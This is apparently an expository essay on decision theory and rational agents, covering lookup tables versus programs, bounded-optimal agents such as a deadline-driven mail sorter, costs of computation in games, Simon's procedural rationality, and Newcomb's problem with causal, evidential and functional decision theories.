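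A lookup table therefore involves two algorithms, one that fills in the table and one that reads it. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a program that needs the products of two numbers from 1 to 100. It can multiply each time, or it can work out all 10,000 products beforehand and look them up. The second method does the multiplication earlier, so only the lookup remains when somebody asks for a product.

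We usually can't tell from a table which algorithm was used to fill it in. If we fill in one table for the vacuum cleaner by running dirt-first on every history, and another by running look-ahead, the two tables will be identical. Look-ahead compares the results of three actions for each entry, but the table it produces doesn't record those comparisons.

### When a table is the best program available

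Russell and Norvig hope that AI can replace vast tables with small programs. They cite the printed square-root tables that engineers and schoolchildren used until the 1970s, which a five-line program for Newton's method has since replaced. A small program can replace a table only if the function has a pattern that the program can exploit, and a simple counting argument shows that most functions don't.

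A function that takes n bits as input and returns yes or no has 2ⁿ possible inputs. Each input has two possible outputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. If we list the inputs in a fixed order, a table for one of these functions only has to store the outputs, which takes 2ⁿ bits. With n = 4, the table is 16 bits long and there are 65,536 functions.

In any programming language, at most 64 of these 65,536 functions have a description 6 bits long, which is 10 bits shorter than the table, because there are only 2⁶ = 64 strings of 6 bits and each describes at most one function. That is at most one function in 1,024. The same limit holds for larger n, because 2^(2ⁿ − 10) is always 1/1,024 of 2^(2ⁿ). Even if we include all shorter descriptions, the proportion stays below one in 500. Saving 20 bits is about a thousand times rarer than saving 10.

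A working program also needs instructions for reading the table, but these get only slightly longer as the table grows. For nearly every function, then, a table with a short reading procedure is almost as short as the shortest program that computes it. For example, a clerk who translates words into code numbers assigned by rolling dice can do little better than keep the codebook, since no rule connects the words with the numbers.

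The tasks that people care about are not a random sample of functions. Their correct answers tend to follow patterns, as the vacuum cleaner's do, so the count doesn't show that tables are best for most of them. The count also measures only length, and a table may be the better choice for a function with a short program if speed matters more than memory. Yudkowsky mentions functions that have few possible inputs and that a program calls often, although he says that multiplication isn't a good candidate.

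### An algorithm that does not reason

Block's machine is an algorithm because it follows a finite list of instructions, but that doesn't mean it reasons. To reason, even in a modest sense, it would have to work out its reply from something else, as look-ahead does when it predicts the effects of three actions and compares their scores. The machine only finds a reply that somebody has already worked out.

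Someone who is sure that the machine doesn't reason might be tempted to deny that it runs an algorithm at all. Yudkowsky comes close to this. He says that even "simple computer program" overstates what happens inside a giant lookup table, which he compares to read-only memory and to balls that roll along switched tracks into a trough. But the tracks have to switch in response to the input, or the same balls would come out whatever the judge typed. Read-only memory also needs a circuit that takes an address and selects the matching row. These procedures are very simple, but they are procedures. (We can say this without deciding whether a rock computes anything.)

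The machine doesn't necessarily reason just because it runs an algorithm and gives intelligent replies. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) avoids that inference by distinguishing code that mostly "computes" from code that "solves". It argues that, with enough memory, a lookup table can reduce computing or inferring to a minimum, and that code that mostly computes isn't relevant to the philosophy of mind. The claim about relevance is too strong, since Block's argument for psychologism depends on this type of machine.

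Vladimir Nesov, a participant in online discussions of decision theory, responded to someone who had asked why we should design could/would/should algorithms at all, instead of lookup tables or jumbles of wires that don't resemble agents. Nesov saw no salient distinction. He wrote that an agent is one kind of jumble of wires, and "a highly compressed representation of what is denotationally equivalent to a look-up table". "Denotationally equivalent" here means that the agent and the table represent the same mapping. A good decision theory would then presumably be a general theory of how to design good jumbles of wires.

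Nesov is right about the mapping, but compression makes a practical difference. An agent much smaller than its table can exist only if the right actions follow a pattern, and it has to compute each action that the table would store. But it may keep working after the table ends, as dirt-first does at the eleventh step.

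## A mail sorter with a deadline and a bet on prime numbers: when deciding has a cost

A program that works out its actions instead of looking them up needs time, and the world may change before it finishes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) builds a theory of agents around this fact. It starts with the agent function and the agent program, as Russell and Norvig do, and adds the machine that runs the program.

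### One program on two machines

At each time step, the machine M takes in a percept, runs the program l for a limited number of instructions, and outputs an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, the action may be null, meaning the agent does nothing and the program continues at the next step. The resulting function, Agent(l, M), maps every possible percept history to the action that M outputs at the end of that history when running l.

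The look-ahead vacuum cleaner shows why this function depends on M as well as on l. As before, look-ahead takes two steps per action on a slow machine and one on a machine that is twice as fast. Suppose that it reads its sensors only when it starts a new choice. Two of the function's rows then look like this:

| Percepts so far | Look-ahead, slow machine | Look-ahead, fast machine |
|---|---|---|
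| [A, Dirty] | nothing | Suck |
| [A, Dirty], [A, Clean] | Suck | Right |

After the first percept, the slow machine is only halfway through its calculation. If the owner wipes up the dirt by hand, the second percept is [A, Clean], but the program finishes the calculation it began for a dirty square, so the cleaner sucks at a clean one. The fast machine has an answer at every step. Agent(look-ahead, slow) and Agent(look-ahead, fast) are therefore different functions, although the program is the same. The cleaner's original four-row mapping leaves out this difference in timing.

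Feasible(M) is the set of functions that some program on M implements:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M }

The fast machine's function belongs to Feasible(slow) too, since dirt-first acts at every step even on the slow machine. But no program can implement it on a machine that makes only one yes-or-no comparison per step, because one comparison separates only two cases and the first percept may call for any of three actions. The function is still computable, since a program could return the right action a step or two later, but feasibility also requires the action to come on time. Russell and Subramanian conclude that a machine's feasible functions are a much smaller set than the computable ones.

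### The best program for a machine

To compare programs, the designer needs a utility function U that scores whole histories of the environment. The value of a program is the score of the history it brings about:

V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

Here effects(f, E) is the history that results when an agent with function f acts in environment E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average value over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal for M if no other program that runs on M has a higher value.

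The older standard, which Russell and Subramanian call perfect rationality, requires the function with the highest value among all functions. That function doesn't depend on M, and often no program on M implements it. Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer. A program could search every line of play to the end of the game and return the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The function it implements on a real machine would be to make no move until it lost on time.

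A bounded-optimal chess program, by contrast, must exist. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so it can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs. This number is enormous but finite, so at least one of those programs has the best expected score under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which one.

This program will sometimes play a bad move that a longer search would have avoided. That doesn't count against it if every program that searches longer in such positions loses more games by running out of time. We therefore can't find the best program by picking the best move in each position, and we can't find it by picking the best function either, because that function may lie outside Feasible(M).

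The function is still enough to score an agent, as long as it includes the timing. In the formula for V, the program and the machine affect the score only through Agent(l, M), so two programs that do the same things at the same times have the same value. But we can't tell which functions are available without considering the program and the machine.

### Sorting mail against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian work out bounded-optimal programs for an automated mail sorter. A feeder delivers a letter, a scanner reads the handwritten or printed zip code, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. The machine jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the current one. It earns 1 for a letter in the correct bin and 0 for one in the wrong bin. It can also send a letter to a reject bin, which is no worse than misdirecting it.

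The sorter's programs consist of ready-made decision procedures, such as neural networks that read digits. Each procedure has a run time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. For the sorter, the quality is the probability of choosing the correct bin. A program runs several procedures in a fixed order and acts on the recommendation of the best one that has finished. In a small worked example, there are three:

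| Procedure | Run time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Thorough | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The best program depends on how the environment penalizes delay. If the deadline is known, the program should run only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, which is medium for a deadline of six seconds. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, it should run only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. At 0.05 per second, thorough scores 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 for medium and 0.1 for quick.

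Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, and that a signal tells the sorter when it has come. The program "quick, then medium" has an answer of quality 0.2 from the second second to the seventh and one of quality 0.5 after that. Its value is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

because the deadline has a probability of 0.5 of falling in the first of these periods and 0.3 of falling in the second. Adding thorough at the end makes no difference, since it wouldn't finish until the fourteenth second.

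The paper gives "quick, then medium" as a bounded-optimal program for this case, but medium alone has the same value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running quick first gains 0.2 if the deadline falls between two and five seconds, when medium alone would have no answer. It loses 0.3 if the deadline falls between five and seven seconds, when medium alone would already have finished. The gain has a probability of 0.3 and the loss 0.2, so they cancel. If quick had a quality of 0.3, it would be worth running first in case the deadline came before medium finished. The sequence would then be worth 0.30, more than any other program made from these procedures.

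Sequences had a clearer advantage in a simulation of the sorter with letters arriving at random intervals. Russell and Subramanian assumed 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose with run time t as 1 − e^(−0.9t), so a one-second network was right 59% of the time and a five-second network 99%. The best sequence and the best single network both did the most useful work per second when about six letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the sequence was about 7% better on the same hardware. Most of the benefit at such rates came from rejecting fewer letters, because a fast network had usually produced an answer by the time the next letter arrived. The sequence's advantage also grew as arrivals became less regular.

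The accuracy curve is an assumption, so we can learn little about real post offices from the 7%. The proof of optimality is also limited to programs that run these procedures one after another. A program that used one network's partial results to speed up the next might do better.

### Programs that only need a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is a fragile property. If the owner upgrades the machine slightly, a different program may become the best one. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that, for every other program l′ and every sufficiently large n,

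V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is the machine M made k times faster. In other words, the program may be worse than its rivals on equal hardware, but some fixed increase in speed would be enough to make up for it, however complex the environment becomes.

Sorting shows what the definition excludes. Mergesort takes time roughly proportional to n × log n for a list of n items, while some simpler methods take time proportional to n². If we ignore constant factors, the simpler methods take about 100 times as long for a thousand items and 50,000 times as long for a million. This ratio keeps growing with n, so no fixed k can make up for it, and a program that sorts in n² steps is not asymptotically bounded-optimal where speed matters.

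The weaker property allows a single "universal" program to handle many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. With the three procedures above, it runs nothing, then quick twice, then thorough. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, "quick, then medium" produces its first answer after two seconds and never exceeds quality 0.5.

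A fourfold speedup is enough in general because the allotted times double. For any deadline t of at least a second, the first allotment that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the allotments up to and including it add up to less than 4t, so the faster machine finishes them all before the deadline. The universal program also needs a stopping condition. A signal at the deadline is sufficient, but if there is no deadline and time only costs money, somebody has to set a target quality for the program.

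### A bet on a prime number

In the mail room, slow computation hurts a program only by making it act late. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let computation affect payoffs directly. Each player in their games chooses a machine, and the player's payoff depends on the outputs of all the machines and the complexity of their computations. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or a mixture of these. A player may therefore get different payoffs from two machines that always give the same output.

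Their opening example is a bet for one player. The player gets a random odd number with n binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining earns $1.

If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is. But if a test costs c dollars, a correct answer nets 2 − c dollars, so testing is better than declining only if c is less than 1. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once the numbers are large enough.

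A guess beats a guaranteed dollar only if the player is more than 99.9% sure of the answer. Roughly 3% of odd numbers with about 100 binary digits are prime, so a player who always says "composite" is right 97% of the time but still loses about $27 per bet on average.

Suppose two players have different tests, both always correct. The first player's test costs 40 cents to run and the second's costs $1.50. The first player earns $1.60 by testing and the second only 50 cents, so the first should test and the second should take the dollar. The two tests compute the same function, but we can't say whether that function is a good one to have in this bet until we know which algorithm computes it.

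In a more formal version, Halpern and Pass charge a machine nothing if it finishes in less than two units of time and 2 otherwise. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, and testing a number takes more than two. A machine that tests earns 2 − 2 = 0, so the best machine always declines and earns 1.

Yet whatever the number is, some machine would have done better with it. If the number is prime, a machine that prints "prime" without looking at its input finishes in one unit of time and earns 2. This couldn't happen in an ordinary game, where a strategy that is best on average is also best for each input that might occur. If one row of the mapping were wrong, we could correct it and leave the others alone. But a machine with one corrected row has to check whether it has received that input, and the time this takes counts against it.

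### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomness

A game can also have no equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third.

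Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always makes the same move and 2 for using one that randomises. Suppose both players randomise evenly among rock, paper and scissors. Each expects 0 from the game, or −2 after the subtraction. A player who switches to a machine that always plays rock still expects 0 from the game but loses only 1, so switching is better. A player who randomises can gain by switching against any opponent, because the expected payoff of a random strategy is an average of the payoffs for rock, paper and scissors. The best of the three moves does at least as well as that average, and only 1 is subtracted for always playing it.

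So neither player would randomise in an equilibrium. But if both machines have fixed moves, at least one player can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so there is no equilibrium. If one plays rock and the other paper, the first prefers to switch to scissors, then the second prefers to switch to rock, and so on without end.

The argument works for any costs, not just 1 and 2, as long as the three fixed moves cost the same and randomising costs more. Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. It has no equilibrium either, because a machine that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities of the form m/2ᵀ, and none of these is exactly one third. But players can come very close to one third, so there are strategies from which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching. Halpern and Pass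 prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising costs nothing, the players have finitely many deterministic machines to choose from or mix, and the game's probabilities and payoffs are computable.

They see the missing equilibrium as a virtue, because people are bad at randomising. Tournament players study strategies for rock-paper-scissors, which would be pointless if their opponents chose evenly at random. Tennis players switch between serving left and right too often to be random, and their opponents may not exploit this if spotting the pattern takes a lot of work.

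### Automata in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Economists had replaced players with machines long before. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times, they should both defect in the last round, hence also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can nevertheless be an equilibrium if each player has to use a finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of internal states. An automaton with fewer states than there are rounds can't count to the last round, so it can't wait until then to defect. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, the limit can be much larger, as long as one player's limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Rubinstein (1986),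 in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, got a result less favorable to cooperation. In his game, which never ends, players care first about their average payoff and then about having as few states as possible. Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs one state for cooperating and one for defecting. If both players use it, neither ever enters the defecting state, so each prefers to drop it. But a machine without that state always cooperates, and the other player can exploit it. Rubinstein proves that permanent cooperation is never a solution of his game.

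Halpern and Pass subtract points for using memory and reach the opposite conclusion about tit for tat. In their version, the player receives the opponent's last move as an input, so copying it requires no memory. The only way to do better against tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires keeping count of the rounds. With their payoffs, defecting in the last round gains 2 points. If there are 50 rounds and each counts for 10% less than the one before, those 2 points are worth only about 0.01, so even a tiny deduction for memory outweighs the gain.

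The same strategy can therefore be stable or unstable depending on what the theorist assigns a cost to, and neither the game's payoffs nor the strategies themselves determine that choice. Halpern and Pass admit that they could make any computable strategy the best one by assigning a high enough cost to every alternative. An explanation that appeals to costs is therefore only as good as the independent evidence for them. Halpern and Pass suggest looking for such evidence by showing people a counter of the rounds remaining. If people then behave differently, keeping count themselves probably had a cost.

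### Two meanings of "rational"

Herbert Simon had by then given economists terms for this disagreement. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon (1976) calls behaviour substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from "appropriate deliberation". To judge substantive rationality, we need to know only the agent's goals, its situation and what it did, whereas judging procedural rationality also requires knowing how it decided what to do.

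One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and minerals. The prices and contents of the available foods determine which diet that is, and substantive rationality means eating it. A theory of procedural rationality is about how people or computers find the diet and how much work it takes them.

Efficient methods exist for finding the best diet, but for some other problems the obvious method, checking every option, takes too long. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need almost two years. Simon concludes that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient procedures for finding good routes, and that prescribing the best route to somebody who has no way of finding it is pointless.

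The two standards can lead to different judgements of the same behaviour. In one type of experiment Simon describes, subjects predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Always predicting X would be right 70% of the time. Most subjects instead look for a pattern and predict X about 70% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This is a mistake by the substantive standard, but less clearly one by the procedural standard, since looking for patterns is a sensible way to approach a sequence that might have one.

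Bounded optimality differs slightly from both ideas. Like procedural rationality, it applies to programs, but it scores them only by their results. A program that reacts without deliberation can be bounded-optimal if it does well enough. Russell and Subramanian say that what counts at first is what an agent does, not "even whether it thinks at all".

### Can the costs go into the outcomes?

An economist might object that none of this requires a new theory. If thinking takes time or money, the outcomes should include that. We can replace π with a program l in the formula for the expected utility of a policy π, and let U(h) account for the time and money spent running l in each history h. The agent should then choose the program with the highest expected utility.

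The objection is correct about the mathematics, and both *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and *Algorithmic Rationality* maximise expected utility in this way. But we still need to know more than the decision function. Replacing π with l makes algorithms the options, and in the prime bet two algorithms that compute the same function can have different expected utilities. So anyone who makes the objection has to accept that an agent's decision function doesn't determine its expected utility.

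Simon makes a similar reply. He agrees that we can formally treat a limited search as an optimisation, by weighing the resources that more computation would use against its likely benefit and calculating the best point to stop. In his view, this changes the problem from describing the best choice to designing a workable procedure for making reasonable choices.

A harder problem is that somebody has to solve the enlarged decision problem. Suppose the player in the prime bet doesn't know what the test will cost, and thinks 20 cents and $1.80 are equally likely. Testing is then worth $1 on average, the same as declining. For 30 cents, the player can buy an estimate that reveals the cost beforehand. The player then earns $1.80 by testing if the test is cheap, or $1 by declining if it is expensive. The average is $1.40, or $1.10 after paying for the estimate, which is 10 cents more than the player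 would earn without it.

But it took some arithmetic to discover this, and if the time the player spent on it was worth more than 10 cents, the arithmetic wasn't worth doing. To find out whether it was, the player would need another calculation, which would also take time. If a rational agent must always deliberate about whether to deliberate, it can never begin.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard that has this difficulty. Under his "type II" rationality, an agent maximises expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. Russell and Subramanian read this as requiring the agent to find the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision. They point out that finding it takes time too, and is often harder than the original problem.

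The formal theories avoid the regress by assigning no cost to part of the computation. Rubinstein counts the cost of running a strategy but not of finding the best one. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know each machine's cost and which machine is best, which they consider reasonable for players with enough experience of the game. They also sketch a more realistic alternative in which a player starts with a few machines that it understands. One of these machines "thinks", meaning that it looks for further machines or improves the estimates for the known ones. The player can stop it and act at any time, but still needs some way to decide when to do so.

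According to Simon, expert chess players seldom examine as many as 100 branches before a move, and they stop searching when they find a move that is good enough. They don't first work out whether "good enough" is the best place to stop. The regress ends because they follow a rule that they haven't justified by a further calculation, and any agent that acts must do the same at some level. The rule may be a poor one, but the lack of a proof that it is good doesn't make it poor.

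Bounded optimality uses this separation. A program can be the best one for its machine even if it never computes that fact and nobody knows it. A designer who wants to find the best program can do the calculation before the machine runs. The sorter's 40 networks can form about a trillion sequences in order of increasing quality. Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best one by filling in a table, which takes on the order of a million steps. The designer does this once, and the resulting program sorts every letter that comes through the machine. Somebody who faces the prime bet only once can't spread the calculation over many uses, and may do best with a crude rule such as declining any number that looks too long to check.

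## Newcomb's problem: payoffs set by the choice and payoffs set by the reasoning

In the prime bet, two algorithms that give the same answers can earn different amounts because computation costs money. A payoff can also depend on more than the agent's action if somebody predicts that action. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969.

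A being called the Predictor offers an agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor has already predicted the choice, and it put the million in box B only if it expected the agent to take box B alone. It has now left, so nothing the agent does can change what is in the boxes. It has played this game many times and is usually right.

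### The evidential and causal answers

Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to take the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. It therefore uses the probability of each outcome given the action:

Box B alone: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

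So an evidential agent takes box B alone, or "one-boxes". With these sums it would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Let p be the probability that box B is full. The action can't affect p, so taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes ("two-boxing") is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is. The two theories differ on whether the probability that box B is full should be different for the two options. The same question determines whether an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

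Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it a misconception that Newcomb-like problems need a perfect predictor. An artificial agent's programmers know its inner workings and might predict its choices with 90% accuracy.

One-boxers tend to leave with the million, which seems to favor evidential theory. But the theory does badly in other cases. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes an imaginary disease that kills 90% of people who chew gum before they are 50, and only 10% of those who don't. The cause is a gene that also makes people want to chew gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore helps everyone, but it is bad news about one's genes, so an evidential agent avoids it. (Some evidential theorists deny that their theory has this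 result, but the usual form of their defense also seems to lead to two-boxing.)

Many two-boxers say that the gum case and Newcomb's problem have the same structure. In both, something in the past determines the large payoff, and the agent can improve on it slightly. Yudkowsky replies that a causal agent would itself treat them differently if it could bind itself in advance. Before the Predictor makes its prediction, the agent would commit to taking only box B, because the commitment would cause the Predictor to fill the box. It would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that commitment wouldn't change its genes.

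### What the payoff is allowed to depend on

Yudkowsky classifies problems by their mechanism, the procedure that determines what each agent receives. In an action-determined problem, the mechanism uses no facts about the agent except the actions it has already taken. For example, if pressing a brown button releases $1,000 and pressing an orange one releases $10,000, the agent's payoff depends only on which button it pressed.

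In a decision-determined problem, the mechanism can also refer to the agent's decision-type, which is the choice the agent makes in some decision it faces, even if it has not chosen yet. Newcomb's problem refers to the decision-type twice. At 7 a.m. the Predictor fills box B if the agent is the type that will take it alone, and at 8 a.m. the agent acts according to its type. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because we can replace "the agent pressed the orange button" with "the agent is of the type that presses the orange button". But Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the Predictor acts before the agent does.

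A decision-type is one row of an agent's decision function, so anyone who knows that row and the mechanism of a decision-determined problem can work out the agent's prospects without knowing its algorithm. We can call a problem algorithm-determined if its payoffs can differ between algorithms that make the same decisions. Examples are the prime bet and a case Soares and Fallenstein mention, in which an agent might overheat and some actions require more computation than others.

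We can't tell which class a problem belongs to from a record of choices and payoffs alone. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who has chosen vaccine A was sick for a week, and everyone who has chosen vaccine B was sick for a month. People with a certain genotype would be sick for only a day after vaccine B, but by coincidence none of them has ever tried it. The payoff depends on genotype as well as choice, so the problem is not decision-determined, even though the record makes it look as if only the choice matters.

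If the Predictor is fallible, two agents who both take only box B may leave with different amounts. The problem is still decision-determined if every agent who takes only box B has the same 90% chance of finding it full. An average accuracy of 90% doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half of the agents who take only box B follow a fixed rule and the other half deliberate. If the Predictor is always right about the rule-followers but only 80% accurate about the deliberators, its overall accuracy with these agents is 90%, but the rule-followers get $1,000,000 each and the deliberators get $800,000 on average.

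Nozick's own version wasn't decision-determined either. In a footnote, he specified that the Predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes only box B because of a coin toss therefore gets nothing, while one that makes the same choice by reasoning gets the million. Yudkowsky removes this clause and assumes that the Predictor is equally reliable about every agent.

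### Gloria and a one-rule agent

Causal agents do as well as anyone can on action-determined problems. To find out what would do as well on the larger class, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria, who knows the mechanism of the problem she faces. For each decision-type, she works out the possible outcomes, their probabilities, and the expected payoff. She picks the decision-type with the highest expected payoff and takes the corresponding action. She breaks ties alphabetically.

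In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate Predictor, Gloria assigns $900,000 to the type that takes only box B and $101,000 to the type that takes both, so she takes only box B. Her figures are the same as the evidential agent's, but she would chew gum in the other case, because choosing to chew doesn't determine who has the gene.

No agent can have better prospects than Gloria on a decision-determined problem, because the payoffs depend only on the decision-type and hers has the highest expected payoff. This result assumes that she knows the mechanism and that her calculations don't affect her payoff. If they did, the problem would not be decision-determined.

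Yudkowsky argues that an agent who takes only one box need not believe that her choice will somehow put money in it, though a causal agent watching her might think she does. She could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and compares the expected payoffs of the decision-types.

A reflex agent whose only rule is "take box B" is an even shorter program and earns just as much. It can't calculate, and it has no representation of the Predictor or the money. The table compares it with Gloria, a causal agent, and an alphabetizer, which picks whichever label comes first alphabetically, "both boxes" or "box B".

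| Agent | How it chooses | Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloria | Compares the payoffs of decision-types | Box B | $900,000 |
| Reflex agent | Follows one fixed rule | Box B | $900,000 |
| Causal agent | Compares actions with the contents of box B held fixed | Both | $101,000 |
| Alphabetizer | Takes the first label in the alphabet | Both | $101,000 |

If somebody changes the label "box B" to "a single box", the alphabetizer takes that box and earns $900,000 too. In Newcomb's problem, every agent that makes the same choice gets the same payoff, so an agent can succeed without calculating anything, and someone who sees only the winnings can't tell whether the agent reasoned its way to box B or followed a rule.

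We can distinguish Gloria from the reflex agent by changing the amount in box A to $900,000. Taking box B alone is still worth $900,000, but taking both is now worth 0.9 × $900,000 + 0.1 × $1,900,000 = $1,000,000. Gloria switches to both boxes, while the reflex agent still takes box B. This shows only that their decision functions differ, because a lookup table with the right answer for every amount box A might contain would make the same choices as Gloria.

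### Pay for alphabetical order

In some hypothetical problems, the method of choosing does affect the payoff. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that offers a parent two boxes, box A containing $1,000 and box B containing $2,000. It monitors the parent's thoughts directly and will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by taking the option that comes first in alphabetical order. A parent who takes box A to save the daughter fails, because the parent chose by comparing consequences.

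In a milder version, box A is opaque and contains a million dollars only if the Predictor believes that the agent will choose alphabetically. The alphabetizer takes box A and gets the million. A reflex agent with the rule "take box A" makes the same choice and gets nothing. Gloria can't do any better by taking box A, since she would have chosen it by comparing payoffs. "The type that takes box A" has no single payoff, so the first step of her method fails.

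An AI that could rewrite its own code might still win. Yudkowsky suggests adding an exception to its program so that, if it has to choose between two labelled boxes from 7 to 8 a.m. on July 3, 2109, it takes the alphabetically first one without calculating the consequences. An expected utility maximiser would have good reason to make this change. He doesn't think the problem counts against expected utility, because any method of choosing would look bad if somebody threatened everyone who used it.

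### Which problems are fair tests?

Two-boxers can say the same about Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. On this view, the one-boxers' million would be no better evidence of rationality than the alphabetizer's.

Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse than other agents on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. The alphabetical problem isn't fair. He argues that Newcomb's problem is fair because the Predictor doesn't care how anyone reaches a decision. If the Predictor hated causal decision theorists and left box B empty whatever they chose, they could rightly complain, and they would be right to take both boxes. But the actual Predictor fills box B for a causal decision theorist who is going to take only that box, whatever the reason.

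Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make a similar reply, though they defend a different theory, in which an agent chooses the output of the function it computes. They distinguish the claim that agents don't control which decision procedure they use from the claim that they don't control what they do. This distinction is less secure for a deterministic program than for a person. Fixing the program and its input also fixes its output, so it isn't obvious why the program should be answerable for what it does but not for the procedure it uses.

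A deeper objection applies to every problem that isn't action-determined. The purpose of deliberation is to find the action with the best effects. A payoff that depends on the deliberation other than through the action it selects is arbitrary, like a prize for believing that the sky is green, so an agent that ignores it isn't deliberating badly.

Yudkowsky thinks the best answer to this objection is a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert. The man promises a reward if the driver takes him home, but he can't lie convincingly. He never does anything that would be worse for himself, so once he is home he will have no reason to pay. He knows this, and the driver can see that he knows it, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

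If the trip costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100, a selfish driver gains $80 by rescuing a man who will pay and loses $20 by rescuing one who won't. The trip is worthwhile if the probability of payment is above 20%. The driver needs to predict the man's behaviour for the same reason a lender needs to predict whether a borrower will repay, and isn't trying to reward irrationality.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the reward is $1,000, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If that means the driver is right 99% of the time about both types of traveller, the type that pays has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and the type that doesn't pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Both causal and evidential agents refuse to pay once they have reached the city, because paying then only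 costs them money.

A causal agent might pay to protect its reputation, so that other drivers will help it later. Yudkowsky accepts this reason if drivers judge people only by their past actions. But people also blush and stammer, and a driver who notices is responding to what the traveller is going to do. Yudkowsky argues that if the driver's response depends even slightly on that future choice, the causal calculation is slightly wrong, though the error may be too small to change what the agent chooses.

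The hitchhiker's case shows that predictors are not an arbitrary invention. It is a weaker defense of decision-determined problems in particular, because it isn't purely one of them. As Yudkowsky points out, some people may blush more than others depending on how they reason, and some sincerely believe that they will pay but are mistaken. Two travellers who would both pay could therefore have different chances of a ride. If we should take predictors seriously because they exist in real life, we should also take seriously payoffs that depend partly on the algorithm.

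### The two-boxer's answer

The two-boxer can accept all of these figures. Yudkowsky quotes a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce in which Irene, who took one box, asks Rachel, who took both, why she isn't rich. Rachel replies that she was never the type of person the Predictor would leave a million dollars for, so she took the $1,000 because it was the most she could get. She admits that she would like to be Irene's type, because she would then have had Irene's options, but she doesn't think this implies that Irene chose well. A person with the dangerous gene might similarly envy people without it and still be right to chew gum.

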